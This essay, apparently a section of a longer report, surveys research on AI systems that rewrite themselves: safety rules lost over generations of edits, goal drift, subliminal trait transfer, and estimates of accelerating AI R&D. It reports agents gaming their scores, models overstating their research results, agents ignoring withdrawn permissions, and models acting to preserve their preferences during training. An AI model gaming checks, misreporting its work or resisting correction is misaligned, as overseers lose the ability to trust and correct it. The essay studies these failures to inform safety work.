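Even a model that introspects poorly could learn about itself by reading its weights, if weights were easier to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most single neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, are understandable. Researchers have generally thought neurons are a poor place to start because each one mixes several unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers reported a compatible finding, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

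If this holds for the largest models, it weakens the argument that self-improvement must be slow because networks are opaque. A model could label its own neurons and then look for the ones involved in a particular mistake, as a programmer searches for a faulty function.

A list of what each neuron does falls far short of explaining how a model reasons. A neuron with one clear function may contribute to thousands of calculations, so weakening it to correct one mistake could cause others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents often broke themselves when editing their own code, even though anyone can read that code.

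### How to tell insight from trial and error

Present systems can edit almost every layer of themselves, from their prompts to their weights. They understand the scaffold roughly as a programmer does, but understand only parts of what happens in their networks. The experiments on weights don't show how much of the improvement came from understanding, because each model could try many edits and keep the best. If each random edit had a 5% chance of helping, the chance that at least one of twenty would help would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

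A better experiment would give a model its weights and a weakness to correct, and allow it only one edit, with no test runs beforehand. The model would also have to predict which of its answers the edit would change. Researchers could then compare the result with three others:

- *Random edits* of the same size and in the same layers. If the model's edits are no better, it does not understand what it is changing.
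- *Edits based on false readings*, in which the researchers secretly replace the model's hidden states with those of another network. If the edits work just as well, the model is using a general recipe and not what it observed about itself.
- *Edits by an equally capable model of a different design*, the comparison that would reveal any special insight into itself.

If a model did better than all three across many different weaknesses and correctly predicted the side effects, it would be improving itself through the kind of insight Yudkowsky imagined in 2002. If it did better than the first two but only equalled the other model, it would still be a capable AI researcher.

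## Whether goals and safety rules survive repeated rewriting

Most experiments on agents that rewrite themselves measure skill. An agent can gain skill and still lose a rule it used to follow, and several groups have looked for such losses. They have measured three different things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent that looks after a small firm's computers has rewritten itself many times:

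- *Lost safety behaviour.* It no longer asks before deleting a backup, perhaps because its new search routine misses the instruction to ask.
- *A gamed score.* The firm counts closed repair requests, so the agent closes some without repairing anything.
- *A changed goal.* The agent has come to value closed requests for their own sake, and pursues them even where nobody counts them.

The firm could address the lost behaviour by restoring the instruction and the gamed score by measuring repairs more carefully. If the argument for goal preservation is right, an agent with a changed goal would have a reason to resist correction.

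### A permission check that goes out of date

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the best-controlled study of lost safety behaviour. It describes a program that checks whether it has permission before every protected action. A later version saves time by storing the answer and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token (a kind of digital pass) changes. This version passes every test.

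The service then introduces delegated permission, so a user's access can depend on a grant from someone else. If that person withdraws the grant, the version number on the user's token stays the same. The rewritten program therefore keeps acting on the withdrawn permission, while the original program remains safe because it checks permission every time. The rewrite relied on the version number changing whenever a user's access changed, which was true when the tests ran but became false once access could be delegated.

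Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens by having language models edit such programs over several generations. They told the models to lower running costs while ensuring that the programs respected every permission. In each generation, the model wrote two new versions, and a validation gate tested them alongside the current one. The tests recorded unauthorised actions separately from permitted work, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

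After four generations, the researchers introduced a kind of permission that the earlier tests had not covered. All the original programs still worked, but 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited were unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

### How old scores keep a fault running

A system that stores its earlier versions should be able to recover from such a fault by restoring a good one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the selection code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of past agents, and with a similar system, OpenEvolve. They ran 48 separate histories and introduced the new kind of permission after eight rounds of editing.

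In 22 of the 48 histories, the system kept choosing the same unsafe program up to the hundredth round, even though the archive held a correct one. It ranked programs by the scores they had earned before the change. In one history, the unsafe program dated from the third round and had a stored score of 0.108, but it would have scored zero on the current tests. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth rounds went unused. When the researchers updated the scores, the system immediately switched to the program from the thirteenth round, before anyone had written new code.

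The next table compares the two scoring methods after the same number of edits. The main tests included the new kind of permission. The independent tests combined events in ways the main tests did not.

| Result in 48 histories | Old scores kept | Scores updated |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on the independent tests | 25 | 3 |
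| Fully correct on the independent tests | 6 | 43 |

Updating the scores removed every failure that the main tests could detect, and most of the others. One of the three programs that remained unsafe stored a decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. When it rechecked request A, it updated the shared number, which made its old decision about request B look current. The main tests never presented events in the order that would have exposed this.

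### When every version fails

Current tests are not enough if the system has no safe version to run. Many improvement loops keep the current program when they reject every proposed replacement. This is sensible if the current program works, but if it has failed too, the system keeps running a program with a known fault.

Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for two repairs of each. Both repairs failed in six cases (14%) for GPT and eight (19%) for Sonnet. In all fourteen cases, a loop that kept the current program stayed unsafe, while one that fell back on the original program was safe. That difference follows from the loops' rules, because the original program was correct by design. The informative result is how often even strong models failed to repair the program.

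Three other models tried to repair the same 42 programs over six generations. When they edited the failed version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they restarted from the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, so models that are better at editing may have less need to restart.

Safety checks add to the cost of running a program, so an editor that is trying to save money has a reason to remove them. In one recorded case, a program kept publishing material after the user withdrew consent. The repaired version handled all four test requests correctly, but its cost rose from 16 units to 50 because it checked with the user each time. In a follow-up experiment, 83 of the 88 changes that made a safe program unsafe also made it cheaper. But programs that had to pass the full tests in every generation ended up correct and cost over 43% less to run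 than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests.

### What Zhang and colleagues held fixed

The editing model never changed in these experiments, and it worked on a separate program. The researchers supplied the safety rules, a correct starting program and accurate tests. The model decided only which changes to propose, one of the four decisions in the improvement loop.

This limits what the study shows about an agent that rewrites its own editor, but it strengthens the conclusion that keeping an agent from choosing which programs stay in use does not by itself make its successors safe. The unsafe programs stayed in use because of selection rules that people had written. Whoever makes these choices has to recheck old versions when conditions change and decide in advance what should run if nothing passes. An agent that controlled its own tests could make the same mistakes, and nobody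 outside would be there to notice them.

### Safety lost while learning something else

The permission experiments gave the editor an explicit safety rule. But in many systems, safe behaviour comes from the model's training and is not written in the agent's code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined whether this trained behaviour survives when agents change their weights, memory, tools or working procedure.

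In one self-training method, a model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model tested with this method became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. Another agent, which operated a computer, lost its tendency to avoid fraudulent websites.

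Changes to an agent's notes had a larger effect in some tests. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on a large Qwen model collect strategies from ordinary programming tasks in its notes for three rounds. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without notes and 54.4% with them. Telling it to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised the figure to 66.9%. Because the baseline agent had no notes at all, part of the drop may have come from the amount of added text rather than what the agent had learned.

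A new procedure can be harmful even when each step looks harmless. An automatic search for better ways to write code selected a procedure that makes three attempts and picks one. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, which do more damage than vague ones when the request is harmful.

The study's results on tools are weaker evidence of drift because they don't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves. Agents that wrote and reused tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of tests on average, often because the tool had a security flaw.

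### Drift from experience alone

An agent's behaviour can also change when only its record of what has worked well changes. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. They deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. They then gave the model rounds of easy problems, which it could solve without the tool, and added the results to its prompt.

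Five rounds of contrary experience undid the preferred behaviour that training had taught one version of the model. It used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the model without this training fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so it finished ahead.

In another experiment, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. When four colluders were enough, training reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%, but the rate then climbed as agents saw others succeed. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the rate fell, often almost to zero.

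Han and colleagues call this a collapse of alignment, but the agents' goals may not have changed. An agent that had always wanted the largest reward, and at first expected to get it by obeying, would have acted the same way. The model's weights also stayed the same during these rounds, so deleting the record would return each agent to its starting point.

In practice, people may restore one part of an agent and forget another. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with a model whose standing self-description instructed it to be careful and mention uncertainty. Tallam replaced the description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent collect memories while users praised speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

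A second model scored how decisive and free of caveats the agent's answers were on five difficult tasks, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the original description returned. The share of the change that survived was therefore:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Tallam calls this figure a hysteresis ratio, from the physics term for an effect that persists after its cause has gone. The experiment is small and preliminary, and it did not include for comparison an agent that collected memories of the same users under its original description. Those users had asked for speed, so an agent that had been careful throughout might also have remembered their wishes and become quicker. Whatever the exact figure, an engineer who restores the firm's agent to an old prompt would have to check its notes as well.

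### Drift without self-modification

Agents also stray from their instructions when they cannot rewrite anything, and studies of self-modification need to allow for this. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had models manage a simulated investment fund. The agents had to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, but first they had to pursue profit for a while to build up the fund. The researchers then checked whether the agents returned to the original goal.

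GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, kept buying the right shares even after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest version of the test it kept most of the shares it should have sold. When the researchers erased the conversation but left the investments in place, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit-seeking period. The agents had apparently been copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. These models are now old, but the mechanism resembles the one in Han and colleagues' experiments.

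Drift can also lead an agent towards caution. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, then added comments to the code that argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini disobeyed in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks when the instruction was to skip a security check for speed and the comments argued for security. It rarely disobeyed when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted towards less safe behaviour, exporting personal data without removing names after comments argued that this made the data more useful.

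Researchers studying self-modification should therefore compare the agent with an unmodified one that has had the same conversations. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison using agents that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. Over six generations, a model revised the notes these agents worked from and how much of a conversation they kept. The researchers then had a simulated customer withdraw permission for an action, and checked whether the agent still proposed it after some unrelated conversation.

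The agents did so in 63 of 672 tests before any revision and in 57 of 672 afterwards. Every failure occurred when there was a delay between the withdrawal and the test. The agents had this weakness from the start, and rewriting did not detectably make it worse. Without the first measurement, a researcher might have blamed all 57 later failures on self-modification.

### Gamed scores

In an early case of a self-modifying program gaming its own measure of success, one of Eurisko's rules claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a modern case. The researchers gave their system the separate task of stopping its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent scored high on the researchers' test without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that gaming was more common when the agents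 could see it.

Reading its own code helps an agent find its faults, but reading the code of its tests also lets it learn how to pass them without improving. Hiding the tests reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it, because an agent can learn what earns a high score from the scores alone.

An agent may also game a score because of what it remembers. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a convenient action had usually earned good ratings. A service agent, for instance, had received high marks for giving refunds. Given these histories, several leading models chose the well-rated action against the interests of the customer or the company in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the histories. The figure measures how easily such histories mislead a model, but not how often they arise, because the researchers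 wrote them to tempt the agents.

In a longer simulation, a service agent that built up its own history behaved stably for fifty rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and began to offer refunds freely. Self-training had eroded safety gradually, but here a single event changed the agent's behaviour. A check every fifty rounds could have passed this agent shortly before it changed.

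### Agents that may rewrite their own values

None of these agents could revise a statement of its values. Liang and colleagues let some of their agents do so, in the study where an agent improved a problem-solving program over 15 sessions. They first measured the effect of values that the agent could not change, using six programming tasks that included packing circles into a square, playing two games and finding equations that fit scientific data. For each task, they ran ten agents with each set of values and ten with none.

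They report the difference between two groups as Cliff's delta, which compares every run X in one group with every run Y in the other:

δ = P(X scores higher than Y) − P(Y scores higher than X)

A δ of 1 means that every run in the first group did better than every run in the second, and 0 means that neither group had an advantage. Over all six tasks, agents with values favouring openness to change scored higher than agents with none (δ = 0.38), and agents with values favouring conservation scored lower (δ = −0.27). Compared directly, openness beat conservation with a δ of 0.58, so a run with openness would do better about 79% of the time if there were no ties. The effect ranged from 1.00 on the geometry problem to −0.02 on the game 2048. Irrelevant text of similar length made no significant difference overall.

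The researchers then repeated the geometry problem with agents that could edit their values and carry the changes forward:

| Starting values | Average score with fixed values | Average score when the agent could revise them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between openness and conservation shrank by about two thirds. The statements grew to several times their original length and filled up with advice about the particular task. So within 15 sessions, most of the researchers' guidance on the agent's general approach had lost its effect, although nobody had asked the agent to abandon it.

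The agent should have kept the statement if it treated openness as a final goal, or even if it treated openness only as a means to a high score, because openness led to the best scores. Neither account fits these results. The agent apparently could not foresee which edits would help, an ability that the theory of goal preservation assumes.

Even a rewrite meant to keep the same values can change their effect. When Liang and colleagues rephrased the openness statement as a set of rules, the average score on the geometry problem fell to 559,659. The new version was also longer, so the wording may not be the only cause. But an agent tidying its own instructions could easily both rephrase and lengthen them.

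### Traits that pass through training data

When an agent writes the training data for its successor, the successor may pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

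Training moves the student's weights towards whatever would produce the teacher's choice of numbers, without the student decoding a message. In some models, the same adjustment also makes the student more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups this with other kinds of covert influence, in which human readers and models that check the data find little trace of the trait. The student may not inherit exactly the same trait. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), it often takes on a related preference, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

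Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained the student with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of adjustments to add to them. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized set of adjustments and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training, one model named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%, but only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening line it had seen in training.

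Cloud and colleagues had suggested that subliminal learning might require the teacher and student to start from the same weights, which would have limited it to closely related models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two models need not share starting weights, original training data, size or architecture.

Subliminal learning might help a self-modifying agent's successor keep its predecessor's preferences without anyone intending this, but it could also preserve a fault that the predecessor had picked up. A validation gate that only inspected the training data would miss both. The firm's engineer would have to test the successor's behavior under more than one prompt.

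### How little is known about changed goals

The preferences in these experiments are mostly for animals, and a model that names wolves when asked for its favourite animal may do nothing else to favour them. To show that an agent's goal had changed, researchers would need to see it pursue something new in many different situations, with no notes or prompts encouraging it and no score rewarding it. An agent with a goal in the theory's full sense would also protect that goal.

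The studies offer only partial evidence on whether goals survive repeated rewriting. Arike and colleagues asked their trading agents at the end of each run what goal they were following, and those whose behaviour had drifted often named a mixture of emissions and profit. This is closer to a changed goal than a missed safety check is, but the drift depended on a long record of profit-seeking in the conversation. Other researchers have found that some models act during training in ways that help them keep their existing preferences. This suggests that a motive to preserve goals can arise in practice, but it does not show how well a goal would survive many rewrites.

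Most of the experiments could hardly have detected a changed goal. Zhang and colleagues kept the editing model fixed, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also ran on a model with fixed weights. Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments did change the weights, but they measured which harmful requests a model refused. That test would give the same result whether a model refused fewer requests because it could no longer recognise harmful ones or because its goals had changed.

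A more direct experiment would let an agent rewrite its weights and instructions over many generations while an unmodified copy did the same work. Researchers would then remove both agents' notes and give them unfamiliar tasks in which the original goal and the usual measure of success required different actions. They would also let the rewritten agent choose whether to restore its earlier version. If the rewritten agent consistently pursued something the copy did not, and declined the restoration for that reason, its goal would have changed. If it simply performed worse, or returned to its old behaviour once the notes were gone, the rewriting would have damaged its skills or habits without changing its goal.

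## Whether the gains from self-modification build on each other

The experiments on scaffolds and weights cannot show whether each gain makes the next one easier, because they were short and researchers kept the model, the tests or the training method fixed. On a larger scale, AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, and several groups have tried to measure how much this has sped up progress.

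### A simple model of the feedback

Let A be an AI's capability, in units where an AI with twice the capability does research twice as fast. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. A simple model connects the two:

A = E^r

The AI does all the research in this model, so it adds effort at a rate proportional to A. The exponent r is the number of times capability doubles when total effort doubles. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI is by then working twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

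2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If r is 1, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed. If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 41 months, which only shows that the model must fail at some point. If r is 0.5, capability keeps rising by the same amount every month.

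The exponent measures the returns to research, not its pace. If the first doubling took ten years instead of one, the model with r at 2 would take about 34 years to run away. The model also leaves out the computing power and time that experiments need.

### Estimates of the returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a model of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for Forethought. They defined a software intelligence explosion as runaway progress from better algorithms, without more or better chips. They thought r was probably above 1 but were far from certain. Some of the best data came from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

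In later work for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If the first doubling took twelve months, growth would accelerate mildly at 1.2, with the second doubling taking 10.7 months and the third 9.5. The second doubling would take almost three years at 0.4 and about seven months at 3.6, so the estimates leave open whether growth would accelerate.

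Estimates of r can also be too high if they count gains from bigger computers as gains from research. Many new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might never reach the scale where the design helps much. Davidson thinks the error is small because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and scale does not change much in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

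### Computing power and waiting time

Researchers can't tell which of their ideas work without running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that includes both inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the speed of the researchers while computing power stays fixed multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. With this change to the growth model, successive doublings take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months if r is 2, so the acceleration almost disappears. If r is 1, they take 12, 16.4 and 22.4 months. Growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is more than the estimate for image recognition.

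Eth and Davidson's main reply was that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments each time the AI's capability doubles, both inputs grow together and the threshold for r returns to 1. They added that AIs could run more of their tests at small scale and choose them more carefully. Long training runs would slow an explosion, but an AI could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them.

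Whether the gains build on each other depends mainly on whether small experiments are good enough. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, and the answer depended on how the calculation was set up. In one version the two replaced each other easily, so many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra researchers added almost nothing without extra chips. Davidson's hypothetical design fits the second version, since a small test would hardly show its value.

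### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questioned whether growth in AI's intelligence could accelerate for long enough to take it far beyond people. He argued that the claim that it could is extraordinary and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence. He pointed out that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. He also doubted that intelligence grows in proportion to quantities such as computing power, whose exponential growth has brought only steady gains in the strength of chess and Go programs.

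His best-known example is the computer chip. Keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so ideas clearly got harder to find. But r was still about 5, because chip density doubled roughly twenty times over four decades while research effort doubled only about four times.

Thorstad's point about units is harder to answer. The growth model assumes that twice the capability means twice the research speed, but a chip with twice as many transistors does not make its designers twice as fast. Nor does an AI that trains with half the computing power necessarily have ideas that are twice as good. If doubling efficiency raises research speed by only a fifth, progress would not accelerate even with an r of 2. But he is criticizing the idea of growth that continues for a very long time. Progress could accelerate for two years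 before running into every limit he lists, and that might still leave AI far more capable than its overseers had planned for.

### How much faster progress has become

The most direct measurement of speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its published estimate uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

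Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Readers cannot check that figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

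If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through bigger training runs and better algorithms, and AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
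2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that number, or four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The match with Cotra's figure of ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because each step of the calculation multiplies the uncertainty of the one before. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only about three. People are also poor judges of how much a tool has helped them. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely,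 if the claim meant that AI was as useful as having everyone do four hours of work in each hour.

Tadepalli disputes the second step. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power, so the computing power for experiments probably did not stay on its old trend. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of software progress through labour alone requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. If computing power for experiments also doubles, they need to work only twice as fast. Tadepalli estimates that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the change, but computing power for experiments is a separate quantity.

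Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Large gains therefore did not depend on ever larger training runs, which helps the case for a software explosion. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as one would expect if the experiments behind the better algorithms used a lot of it.

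### How much of the research AI does

Other figures measure AI's share of the work, not its effect on speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks yet speed up the company only slightly if people still had to do the slowest ones.

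Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) finds that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that a researcher's output has more than doubled. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold because an AI can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

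### Faster coding and weak invention

Tests of whether AI can invent new methods are much less encouraging. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports.

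Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in July 2026, in the experiment on unpublished conference papers that Salvaggio cites. They ran it because, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains, most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, unlike much real research. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each of two questions, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

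These tests are demanding because Epoch compared its models with a paper chosen for its success, which most human researchers would probably also fail to match on their first try. The sample is also small, with only two questions and one technique. Still, the results agree with one another and with the expectations of researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), who rated engineering as easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

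None of this contradicts METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research without having any of the ideas. Suppose a team needs ten weeks to write the code for each new idea and two weeks to run the experiment. If AI cuts the coding to one week, the team can test an idea every three weeks instead of every twelve, or four times as many, with people still thinking of every idea. Even instant coding would only raise the rate to one idea every two weeks, six times the original. To go faster, the team would need more computing power or shorter experiments, and it would run out of ideas if it tested them faster than people could think of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already hit this kind of limit, with human code review as the next bottleneck.

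In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a new optimiser called Muon cut the training time by 21% in October 2024, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights, came from original human research. The contest's records now also list four recent improvements made with AI's help. In a separate task, an AI system made a routine from a protein-folding program over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the task said its strategy was like that of the best people, "but executed better". Gains like that are useful, and a company could collect thousands of them. It is less clear whether they lead to further gains, because a routine that already runs close to the limit of the chip can't be made much faster, while a new method can lead to a whole line of further work.

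### A single step or a loop

When an agent doubles its speed, the gain could be a one-time improvement or the first in a series where each improvement helps produce the next. For example, if an agent that maintains a small firm's computers learns to do every repair in half the time, the gain happens only once unless the agent uses the time it saves to improve itself further.

The writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time gain. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar amount. If coding agents had added a second doubling to the first, the leading models as a whole should now be improving at about four times the original pace, but each company had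 sped up only once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the 2024 part of this account, since it dates a 90% acceleration across the industry to April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, but it overlooks the possibility that ideas get harder to find, in which case a company needs more and more research effort just to hold a faster pace. A straight line after the jump could therefore mean that AI's help is growing every month and only just keeping up. It could equally mean that the new kind of training keeps producing gains as companies spend more on it, and we can't tell which from the slope of the line.

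In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's public models alone could support a case for one jump with the model Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That case is harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks.

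Gains can also build on each other through revenue, when better models bring in money that buys chips, which speed up research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. This loop depends on customers, chip factories and power stations, and would slow down if any of them did. A loop that runs through software alone could go much faster and would give people outside the company fewer signs of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that nearly all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

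Two kinds of data would help most. The first is the computing power a company spends on experiments each month, which would show how much of the acceleration Tadepalli's explanation covers. The second is the gain in training efficiency from new algorithms, measured at a fixed scale and compared with the labour and experiments that went into it. This would give an estimate of r for the research that matters, instead of for chess or image recognition.

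The most informative test would be a controlled comparison inside a company. One research team would use the newest model, another its predecessor and a third the version before that, all with the same computing power for several months. If the newest model helps no more than its predecessor did, the speed-up was a single step, however large. If each generation helps more, the gains do build on each other, but progress accelerates only if they grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose each generation takes 30% more research than the last. If each new model makes researchers 50% faster than the previous one did, the next generation arrives in 13% less time. If it makes them only 20% faster, the gains still build on each other, but each generation takes 8% longer than the one before.

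## Whether outside oversight can keep pace

A steady stream of self-modifications could overwhelm the people who have to check them, even if the gains never build on each other. An agent can change itself faster than people can read the changes, and the changes may become harder to understand. A test that one version passed is weaker evidence about the next, and overseers may come to depend on the systems they are supposed to check.

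### More changes than people can read

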